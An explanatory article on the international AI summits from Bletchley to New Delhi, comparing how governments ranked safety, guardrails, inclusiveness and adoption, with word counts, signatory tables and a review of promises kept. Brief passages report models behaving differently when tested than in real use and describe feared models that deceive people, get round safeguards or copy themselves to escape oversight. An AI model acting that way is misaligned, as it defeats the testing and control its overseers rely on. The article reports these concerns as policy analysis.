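# Safety, guardrails, inclusiveness and adoption as competing priorities in AI governance

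## Four priorities and what it means for them to compete

AI governance is the work of deciding how people may build and use artificial intelligence, and who gets to decide. It includes laws, technical standards, company policies and agreements between states. Governments often write about four aims for it: safety, guardrails, inclusiveness and adoption. Most governments endorse all four, often in the same document, but they differ over which should come first when time, money or attention is short. They have disagreed about this at the four international AI summits since 2023.

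The technology has improved a great deal over those years. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that governments requested at the first summit, found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December 2026 the strongest models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems had proved mathematical results that had defeated specialists for decades. Use has spread too. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that one person with several accounts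 or devices can be counted more than once.

### The four aims

Safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The concern is that new capabilities arrive before anyone understands them well. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments identified particular risks at the "frontier". Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some governments have also founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States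 announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

A guardrail is a legal, organisational or technical limit on how someone may build or use an AI system. People who press for guardrails fear that good intentions will give way under commercial pressure, and that people harmed by a system will have nobody to hold to account. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts what firms may do with personal data, is a legal guardrail that predates current chatbots but still applies to them. Guardrails are one means of pursuing safety, but a government can also pursue it by funding research, which limits nobody. It can impose guardrails for other ends, such as protecting privacy or children, that have little to do with frontier models. The least binding guardrails are voluntary commitments,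 which are public pledges, usually by companies, that no law enforces. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for testing their most capable models and for responding when a model reaches a danger threshold.

Inclusiveness means sharing AI's benefits, the means to build it and a say in its rules, both across countries and within them. The concern is that a few rich countries and large firms will keep all of this to themselves. For example, fewer people use AI in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where low-resource languages (those with little digital text or speech for training and testing AI) dominate. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found this even after adjusting for income and internet access, which suggests that a cheap phone and a good connection would not close the gap by themselves. Much of the argument about inclusiveness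 concerns developing economies, the countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. This category includes Malawi, Brazil and China, whose needs have little in common.

Adoption is the use of AI by people, firms and public bodies. Governments that put it first worry that without it they will lose growth and have poorer public services while other countries move ahead. At the New Delhi summit, governments took note of the Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary scheme for copying AI applications that have worked in one region and scaling them up in others.

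Adoption can rise without inclusiveness improving. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used AI in the first quarter of 2026. 凤凰网 reports that these shares rose to 28.8% and 16.2% in the second quarter. The gap between them grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but their ratio barely changed, so whether inclusiveness got worse depends on whether one judges it by the gap or the ratio.

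### The summits

According to TIME (2026), the series began as a forum for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. Its agenda then widened with each new host.

- **November 2023, Bletchley Park.** Britain held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, and concentrated on frontier AI.
- **May 2024, Seoul.** South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May. Leaders met online and ministers in person, and innovation and inclusivity joined safety on the agenda.
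- **February 2025, Paris.** France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February for more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, with investment and adoption to the fore.
- **February 2026, New Delhi.** India held the AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in the Global South, as Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes. About 118 countries took part, by the count in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, and access and adoption led the agenda.

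Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, Swissinfo (2026) reports.

No formal rule decides who hosts a summit. A government volunteers, and the question goes to the previous summit. The Swiss Federal Council's press release *AI Summit 2027* (January 2026) confirmed Switzerland's intention to host and left the final decision to the meeting in Delhi. The choice matters because the host has great influence over the name, the topics and the guest list. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues from shortly before the Paris meeting, asked for a more transparent method. It said that it might be important for the host to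 be home to frontier AI companies, but that requiring this would exclude most countries, and it suggested pairing a leading AI state with another country.

Attendance has also varied. Heads of government, ministers, company executives, researchers and campaigners have come. Company participation is unusual in diplomacy, and Dennis and colleagues think it made the early meetings effective. China has taken part from the start, but the British and Korean hosts invited it only to the ministers' sessions, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

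Nothing that governments sign at these meetings binds them. A treaty binds a state because the state consents to be bound, often by ratifying the text at home. A summit declaration is a political statement that no parliament ratifies and no court enforces. In the New Delhi text, governments repeatedly described initiatives as "voluntary" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

Such loose arrangements have advantages. Dennis and colleagues argue that the series made quick progress on questions that might have taken years through traditional institution-building. The New Delhi list also includes 90 countries, and it is hard to imagine four of them, the United States, China, Russia and Iran, all accepting the same enforceable duties. But a signature is weak evidence of what a government will do. A promise becomes legally binding only if national legislators write it into law, and Bengio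 and colleagues found that a few jurisdictions had begun to do this for some safety practices, while most risk management remained voluntary.

### Four ways to compete

People who say that these aims compete may have quite different things in mind.

A rule can delay a useful product or keep it off the market. US Vice President JD Vance made this complaint in Paris about the General Data Protection Regulation, arguing that it makes selling in Europe so complicated that small firms give up, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. This is plausible because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, and a large firm can spread it over more customers than a small one can. For the same reason, a firm may skip a small or poor market whose rules differ from everyone else's, in which case the guardrail reduces both inclusiveness and adoption there. But Vance only asserted his claim, and a delay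 is a loss only if the product would have done more good than harm in the meantime.

Money and skilled staff can run short even where every rule is sensible. Suppose a health ministry employs five people who understand machine learning. If they spend the year testing a diagnostic system for dangerous errors, they cannot spend it installing the system in rural clinics. The problem is worst in poorer countries, which have so much else to pay for. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data and skills among the barriers to adoption. The counter-argument is that others pay for much of the safety work. Developers pay for their own tests, and at Seoul, ministers whose countries had safety institutes planned to share evaluation data and testing methods. Such work helps with hazards that are the same everywhere, but less with a system that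 gives bad medical advice only in Hausa, because a laboratory in London or San Francisco has little reason to look for that fault.

A summit can cover only so many topics. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that new subjects at Seoul diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. Paris had five tracks (public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance), and safety was one part of the trust track. Dennis and colleagues also saw a benefit in the wider agenda, which could draw in emerging AI powers such as India and make room to discuss who gains from AI.

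In Paris, safety lost the attention of leaders and the main stage more than it lost time on the programme. Several of the roughly 100 side events, held over some ten days, dealt with loss of human control. CSIS recounts that many of the companies that had pledged safety frameworks at Seoul had kept the pledge by then, but none presented its framework at the Paris summit, where they showed new products.

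The deepest disagreement is over whose risks count, and more money or negotiating time would not settle it. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. A British spokesperson complained that it did too little on the harder questions of national security, while the Americans reportedly disliked its stress on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. A draft that satisfied either country might well have displeased many of the 61 signatories.

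The same choice arises in scientific work. For the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They had a fair reason, since other bodies, including a new United Nations panel, study those subjects. Still, someone refused a loan by a biased system might define "safety" more broadly. In a foreword to that report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, linked AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. The definition also depends on who takes part in the discussion. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and none of the ten was a developing economy. India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and others joined only the ministers' statement a day later.

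These disputes have different remedies, so it helps to identify which one is at hand. A quicker approval process can shorten a delay, and shared testing can reduce the number of staff needed, but neither resolves a country's objection that the tests cover the wrong harms.

### When one aim serves another

Governments often deny that these priorities conflict. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and the Swiss organisers describe their two themes for 2027 as complementary. This view is convenient for diplomats, but it has some merit.

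The usual argument that safeguards increase adoption is that they build trust. A patient or a bank customer cannot inspect an AI system, and so has to rely on signs that somebody competent has. If safeguards prevent a scandal, or give people a credible reason to expect none, more people will use the system. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that misuse and malfunctions "can erode trust and impede adoption". But the argument holds only if people know about the safeguard and believe in it, and if distrust was what stopped them from using the system. In a district without reliable electricity, distrust is probably not the obstacle. Adding safeguards also does not always increase use. A basic test for errors may reassure people, while a tenth compliance form may only slow the supplier down.

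Inclusiveness can increase adoption more directly. Microsoft attributes part of the faster uptake in Asia in early 2026 to improvements in how models handle Asian languages. Inclusiveness can also improve safety, since testers who speak a language will find failures that others miss. The Seoul ministers recognised a need for testing methods that take account of linguistic and cultural diversity. Adoption may help safety too, because some faults show up only in use, although the first users then bear the risk. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes tests before release less reliable.

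Two aims can support each other in general and still conflict over a particular hire or clause in a bill. Policymakers must also decide before they have conclusive evidence, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective measures, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence are relevant to these disputes, and they are suited to different questions. In a natural experiment, researchers estimate the effect of a rule or event by comparing people or firms it affects with those it doesn't. In a randomised trial, they assign a treatment by chance, so they can attribute differences in outcome to it.

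| Evidence | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official texts | What did governments agree to put in writing? | Words are cheap, and negotiators often settle on vague ones |
| Records of follow-through | Did governments and companies keep their promises? | Many promises are too loose to check, and signatories often report on themselves |
| Laws | What must firms and public bodies do? | Enforcement may come late or never |
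| Economic models | Under what assumptions does slower or faster adoption pay? | The answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured well |
| Natural experiments | What did a particular rule cost or achieve? | The rule may concern another technology or a much richer country |
| Randomised trials | Does an AI tool help these users in this setting? | Trials are often short, and results may not carry over to other places |
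| Usage data | Who uses AI, and where? | Companies see their own products best, and use is not the same as benefit |
| Recorded harms | What has already gone wrong? | Many harms go unreported, especially where few people are looking |
| Surveys | What do people say should come first? | Answers shift with the wording, and respondents rarely have to give anything up |

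## What governments signed at the four summits

Each summit ended with a text that governments endorsed. The host drafted it and other governments negotiated the wording, so it is a poor guide to what any one government wanted.

### From frontier risk to access

As host in 2023, Britain aimed to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments treated the most capable models as the main problem. They wrote that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict, and that harm could come from deliberate misuse or a failure of control. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and said that "serious, even catastrophic,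 harm" was possible. Bias, privacy and fairness appear only in a list of issues that need to be addressed.

The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to write their own policies based on it, which could differ from country to country. They asked developers to test their systems for safety and to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. One sentence of the declaration supports "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, so even the most safety-focused of the four declarations makes some allowance for adoption.

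The agenda was wider at Seoul, but most of what leaders planned there still concerned safety, as the copy of their agreement held by Australia's Department of Industry shows. They wanted national rules that work together across borders, and a network of safety institutes. An annex lists what the network might do, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests jointly. In the podcast interview *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar describes Seoul as the summit that brought companies formally into the conversation. He heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and attended all four summits.

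France had different priorities, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI shortly before the summit. Cuéllar recalls that Europeans had grown uneasy about being seen only as regulators. The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) focuses on digital divides, market concentration, AI's effect on jobs, and its demand for energy. Governments backed a platform for "public interest" AI, meaning AI that serves a shared social purpose, and observatories to track AI's effects on work and energy use. Governments including Chile, India, Kenya and Nigeria also supported a related foundation, Current AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. On safety, the signatories commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the reliability of information.

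Abhishek Singh, the lead organiser of the New Delhi summit, explained India's three goals for it in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. India wanted countries to discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation. It wanted to present itself as a provider of AI services to the whole world. It also wanted to widen access to data, algorithms and compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI), above all for developing economies. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, cited this third goal as the declaration's achievement, telling reporters that everyone had accepted the aim of making AI resources available throughout society.

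The problem in the New Delhi text is that too few countries can afford AI or obtain the means to build it. Under each of the text's seven pillars, which the organisers called "chakras", governments acknowledge one or more voluntary products. A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, for instance, sets out ways to widen access to basic resources, and a Trusted AI Commons collects testing tools and benchmarks that anyone may use. Governments "take note" of such products six times, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges something without promising to act on it. At Bletchley they wrote "we resolve" four times, but they mostly resolved to keep cooperating, talking and funding research, so the two texts differ less in commitment than in tone.

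### Counting the words

The change of subject is clear from the vocabulary. The table counts words in the body of each text, excluding titles and lists of signatories. The count for "risk" includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based". The count for "adopt" includes only references to adopting AI, not, for example, to adopting a United Nations resolution.

| Word | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
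|---|---|---|---|---|
| "risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| "inclusive" or "inclusivity" | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| "adopt" or "adoption" of AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| "voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, also noticed that "risk" and "safety" no longer appeared in the New Delhi text, and concluded that its core promise was growth and diffusion. That seems right but incomplete, and the table can mislead in several ways.

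The Seoul leaders' declaration is only a little over half as long as Bletchley's, so "safety" occurs in it at about the same rate, though "risk" did become rarer. Three of Seoul's eight mentions of "safety" are in the names of a summit, a set of company pledges and an annex. In Paris, two of the four mentions of "safety" refer to Bletchley and Seoul, and the single "risk" concerns false or manipulated information. On frontier models, Paris was therefore closer to New Delhi than one would infer from the word counts.

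A bigger problem is the choice of text. The day after the leaders' meeting in Seoul, ministers issued a longer statement that uses the word "risk" 22 times, more than at Bletchley. It is also the most specific of the summit documents about what could go wrong. Ministers described models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit. Their statement suggests that the retreat from safety came in the nine months after Seoul, rather than in May 2024 as the leaders' text alone would suggest. They also said that they intended to support the adoption of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance,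 so including their statement would raise Seoul's count for adoption above zero.

Governments still addressed inclusiveness in the New Delhi declaration, but partly in other words. They wrote about "access" six times, and about affordable connectivity and affordable systems. They also called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, which covers part of what others mean by safety. But the new words are narrower than the old ones. "Access" covers AI's benefits and the means to build it much better than it covers a say in the rules. In Paris, governments had reaffirmed a plan for a Global Dialogue on AI governance under the United Nations, where every country would have a seat, and had mentioned human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity. None of these appears in the New Delhi declaration.

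Governments had expressed concern for poorer countries before the summit in India. At Bletchley, they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and close "the development gap", though the declaration included no funding for this. In Seoul, ministers wanted joint research and training with developing countries, and wanted them included in the discussions. In Paris, governments stressed the "need and urgency" of helping them build capacity. The New Delhi declaration, from the only summit hosted by a developing economy, refers to "all countries" and never uses the phrase "developing countries". It gives the subject far more room than the other declarations do, since nearly every pillar concerns it in some way, but it does not commit governments to providing any specific help.

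### Who signed

The signatories vary from summit to summit as much as the wording does. The count of developing economies below uses the World Bank's income classes. The New Delhi count is approximate because a few countries have recently changed class or have none.

| Text | Countries | Developing economies among them | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28, and New Zealand from October 2024 | 10 | EU |
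| Seoul, leaders | 10 | 0 | EU |
| Seoul, ministers | 27 | 9 | EU |
| Paris | 58 | 18 | EU, African Union Commission |
| New Delhi | 90 | about 40 | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development |

These totals vary by source and date. Canada's list for Paris has 60 entries, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the total for India rose from 88 at the end of the summit to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. India's Ministry of External Affairs now lists 92.

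The Seoul leaders, all from high-income countries or the EU, wrote that "all states will be affected" by AI and promised to include a wide range of international stakeholders in future. Far more developing economies signed in New Delhi than at any earlier summit, about four times as many as at Bletchley. Their share of the signatories rose less, from a little over a third to a little under half, because so many rich countries signed too. Three African countries signed at Bletchley, seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, signed the Paris statement but are not on the New Delhi list. Nigeria had also signed at Bletchley and Seoul. The lists don't include reasons, so a missing country may have objected or may simply not have got round to signing.

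The Bletchley declaration has the most alarming language of the four, yet Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the United States all signed it. This shows that developing economies, when a host invites them, have been willing to sign a declaration about catastrophic risk. Bletchley was a small invited group in an unusually anxious year, so it does not prove that 90 countries would accept such a text today. But it does not fit the idea that strong safety language attracts few signatures and weak language attracts many. CEPA makes a version of that argument about New Delhi, where the breadth was "by design" and the declaration creates no firm expectations on testing, disclosure or liability. Bletchley and New Delhi are the only two of the four declarations that both the United States and China signed. China is on neither of the Seoul lists, and the United States did not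 sign in Paris.

### The refusals in Paris

Britain and the United States both declined to sign in Paris, "apparently for contrary reasons", as Law Gazette put it.

The British government gave some explanation for not signing. Britain agreed with much of the statement, but its spokesperson complained about national security and found too little "practical clarity" on global governance. Twycross (2025), a government minister in the House of Lords, repeated this almost word for word in a July 2025 letter to another member, and added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Downing Street denied following Washington. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a spokesperson who said the decision was about national interest and the balance between opportunity and security.

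Not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought refusing to sign risked Britain's credibility as a leader on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision, partly because it doubted the statement's environmental aims and partly because it hoped to work more closely with American partners.

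The British complaint fits the text. The Paris statement does not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, which had preoccupied governments at Bletchley. A note in Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) explains that the statement covers only civil uses of AI, as earlier summits had, but a criminal's misuse of a commercial chatbot would fall within that scope. Britain's conduct a year later fits its complaint less well. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, in which governments said no more about how to govern AI globally and observed only that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important. Either Britain had lowered its standard by then or its stated reasons were incomplete. The United States had also come round to signing, which is consistent with the suspicion that Britain did not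 want to diverge from Washington but does not prove it.

The Americans gave no formal reasons. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but includes the United Nations and the environment, so if the report is accurate, the drafters met one of the three demands.

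The closest thing to an American explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. He said that American AI would remain the world's standard and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it should make workers more productive without replacing them. He also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying they would be "chaining" themselves to a master that wanted their data.

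Vance argued that the companies asking for safety rules are often those that already lead the market, so a government should ask whether a proposed rule would protect the public or the company. This suspicion is reasonable, since large firms can bear compliance costs more easily, but how far it applies depends on whom the rule covers. A testing duty limited to the few developers of the most powerful models would cover the incumbents Vance had in mind and exempt "the grad students" he wanted to protect. In any case, the Paris statement did not regulate anyone, and its signatories had listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities.

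Other speakers disagreed with Vance less than the coverage suggested. Macron told the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward", but DW reports that in a closing address he too favoured cutting red tape, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, objected to all of them. She told Computer Weekly that she often asks people to name the laws that are holding AI back, and that many areas have no such laws or only weak ones. Vance acknowledged that his position did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window", but he did not say which should stay. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes his remark with approval.

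### The American position in New Delhi

A year later the United States signed, but its delegation leader, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, still told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but wondered whether it was more than cosmetic, since he thought forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue still maintained an atmosphere of fear. He compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view could have been a foundation for abundance if people had not abandoned it.

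Kratsios also made an argument aimed at the host's region. He said that focusing policy on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". This is the clearest statement by any government at the summits that safety and inclusiveness conflict, but he offered no evidence for it. He thought developing countries face two barriers in addition to those everyone faces, a lack of finance and a lack of technical skill. Safety rules in Washington or Brussels cause neither, although extra testing could in principle make imported systems more expensive or delay their arrival.

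Kratsios proposed that countries buy American AI technology. He described "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology available, under national control, without waiting to build every part of it at home. To help, the United States would include partner countries' own firms in its export packages, open new lines of credit through its development and export banks, and send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an assessment by attendees from the Washington think tank Brookings, agrees that complete self-sufficiency is out of reach for most countries. But it recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on and spreads its purchases among several suppliers. A country that accepted the American offer in full might find it difficult to use several suppliers, despite what Kratsios said about avoiding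 lock-in.

Kratsios's speech was less hostile to guardrails than the line about global governance suggests. He named two things holding back adoption in the United States, uncertainty about what the rules will be and lack of trust, and said that rules protecting the public are necessary to earn that trust. This is close to Macron's argument in Paris, but they differed over who should make the rules. Kratsios wanted each country to make its own, sector by sector.

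The New Delhi text is emphatically voluntary and non-binding, which helps explain why the United States signed it. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept cooperation on those terms. The text also avoids the subjects that reportedly offended the Americans in Paris. It names no United Nations body, does not use the word "inclusive", and presents AI's demand for energy as a reason to build efficient systems, without mentioning climate. It is not on record whether Indian negotiators removed such things to win American support or never wanted them.

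### Did the series abandon safety?

People who valued Bletchley see the later texts as evidence of a broken promise. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of Paris is the angriest. He writes that companies and researchers had to present their safety work in hotels around the city, a session on the new *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room, and an opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction. He adds that discussion of present-day harms was also "notably muted". If he is right, governments in Paris turned mostly to investment, which weakens the common defence that they were turning from speculative dangers to real ones.

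Before the New Delhi summit, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, complained more mildly that safety was back on the programme, but as one topic among many. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that seven themes would dilute what Bletchley had started, and said that a good consultant would have picked one or two. The safety working group, which Brazil and Japan chaired, had planned a collection of testing tools and a "global governance framework for AI". The declaration includes the collection, as the Trusted AI Commons, but not the framework, unless the "voluntary guidance note" that accompanies the commons is a reduced version of it.

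Abhishek Singh rejected the charge. He told Transformer that the risks of frontier models were still under discussion, but that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley and "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". This is a weak argument about catastrophic risk, because people at Bletchley worried about models more capable than those of 2023, and two years without a catastrophe from weaker models reveal little about stronger ones. Transformer pointed out that in the week before its article, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest systems.

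A better defence is that the later summits brought more countries into the discussion. Cuéllar calls Paris a "predictable and reasonable" turn, and says that New Delhi's discussions of crop yields, public services and family livelihoods did not dilute the safety agenda but were necessary to make one that the rest of the world can join. Some who work on safety concede that their field had neglected most of the world. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, which works on AI governance, told Transformer that failing to bring developing countries into the conversation was "a flaw", and Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, said that mainstream discussion had not adequately included these countries' expertise or circumstances. Adams and others used the New Delhi summit to launch a research network on AI safety in these countries. Jakob Mökander of the Tony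 Blair Institute also saw a diplomatic gain. He told NBC News (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*) that it was good for the world to stop seeing AI only as a race between the United States and China, and that India was rejecting this view more confidently than any other country.

The scale was new. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000 and Cuéllar at half a million, compared with 100 people at Bletchley. But attending a summit does not necessarily give people influence over the rules, and the reply succeeds only if the newcomers eventually help to produce safeguards. The declaration offers little evidence that they have, since it has only one short pillar on security and relies on "industry-led voluntary measures". Brookings is more hopeful because it found a good deal of practical work on testing and transparency at the summit outside the official text. Cuéllar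 defends the wider agenda but thinks governments still do not take loss of control seriously enough.

Both sides accept that the agenda widened and that the summits had given most developing countries only a marginal role. They disagree over whether one forum can handle both safety and the wider agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it can't. He argued after Paris that trying to steer the India summit back towards Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because it would mix subjects that people understand better separately and set their supporters against each other. He wanted a separate process for the gravest security risks, limited to the most advanced models, and thought Washington would accept it more easily because it was narrow.

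### A proposal for two tracks

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) had foreseen the problem before the Paris meeting and hoped to solve it within the series. Their memo for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, had thirty contributors, including Yoshua Bengio, Miailhe, several Chinese experts and Google DeepMind staff, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation. Velasco and colleagues reasoned that the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations already discussed AI in general, while no other forum concentrated on the most capable systems. If the summits drifted into general topics, they would duplicate that work and leave no forum focused on those systems.

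They considered limiting the summits to the safety of advanced AI, which would allow faster progress but might seem overly focused on dangers. They also considered covering all kinds of AI, as France was about to do, but this would involve many more companies and draw the summits into disputes over issues such as how to regulate social media. They proposed dividing the meeting into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI in a small group of leading countries, with the main AI companies as possible observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover how advanced AI can serve the public. Track 1 members would agree their own agenda, the host would choose the topics for Track 2, and political declarations would concentrate on Track 1.

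Lucia Velasco later told Transformer that an AI superpower has little incentive to discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development. A small group can also discuss a particular model's dangerous behaviour in a way that 90 delegations cannot.

Countries left out of Track 1 would be at a disadvantage. Velasco and colleagues proposed criteria for membership such as national AI capability, expert talent and control over leading developers, and suggested fifteen countries and the EU as possible members. China and India are the only developing economies on the list, which includes no country in Africa or Latin America. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile, all of which signed at Bletchley, would move to the second track. Velasco and colleagues defend this in the memo by arguing that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal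 with broader AI questions, and that the summits should still find ways to reflect their needs. Yet a failure in a frontier model could affect a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Paris, and the people who run the Nairobi hospital might reasonably want some say over how much testing is enough.

Velasco and colleagues wanted the summit to rotate between regions, with local Track 1 members bidding to host it. Under their suggested membership, Africa and Latin America would have no eligible bidders. A later version could correct this, since the memo provides for regular reviews of the criteria and they wrote that the right group might change as new countries emerge.

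They also admitted that political will would matter more than design. The core track needs the United States, but a government that rejects global governance outright may not care whether sixteen or ninety members propose it. If nobody described it as governance, a narrow exchange among security experts might still attract the United States, as Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped.

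## What was done about the summit promises

Much of what governments promised at the summits was to keep cooperating, which is a hard promise to break. A few promises were specific enough to follow up, and the table shows where those stood in early December 2026.

| Promise | Deadline | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: a shared scientific account of frontier risks | Later summits | Experts whom governments nominate | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
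| Seoul: a network of AI safety institutes | None | The members | A network since November 2024, with joint tests |
| Seoul: companies publish safety frameworks | Paris summit, February 2025 | No official body; several non-profits | 12 of 20 companies published one, and the best scored 34% |
| Paris: a platform for public interest AI | None for the first projects | Its funders | $400 million pledged, against a target of $2.5 billion |
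| New Delhi: companies share usage data and test in more languages | The Geneva summit is the first natural test | The companies | Hard to separate from what they already did |
| New Delhi: a commons and a charter for wider access | None | Nobody | Voluntary products that governments "take note" of |
| New Delhi: investment in AI infrastructure | Up to 2035 | The investors | Over $250 billion announced, which is not the same as spent |

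### The companies' pledge at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the easiest to check because they set a deadline for publishing a specific document. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Under these frameworks, each company agreed to assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, during training. It must also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will stay below them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or release the model.

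Suppose a company decides that none of its models may help a novice make a known biological weapon. It tests each new model for this ability. If a model has it, the company adds filters to block such requests and protects the model's files from theft. If testers keep getting past the filters, the company has to withhold the model.

The companies choose their own thresholds, with input from "home governments as appropriate", which the text defines as the governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. China is the only developing economy where any signatory is based. The governments of Kenya and Brazil therefore have no stated role in deciding which risks are tolerable, although people in both countries use the models. The commitments also cover only severe risks from frontier models, not ordinary errors such as bad medical advice.

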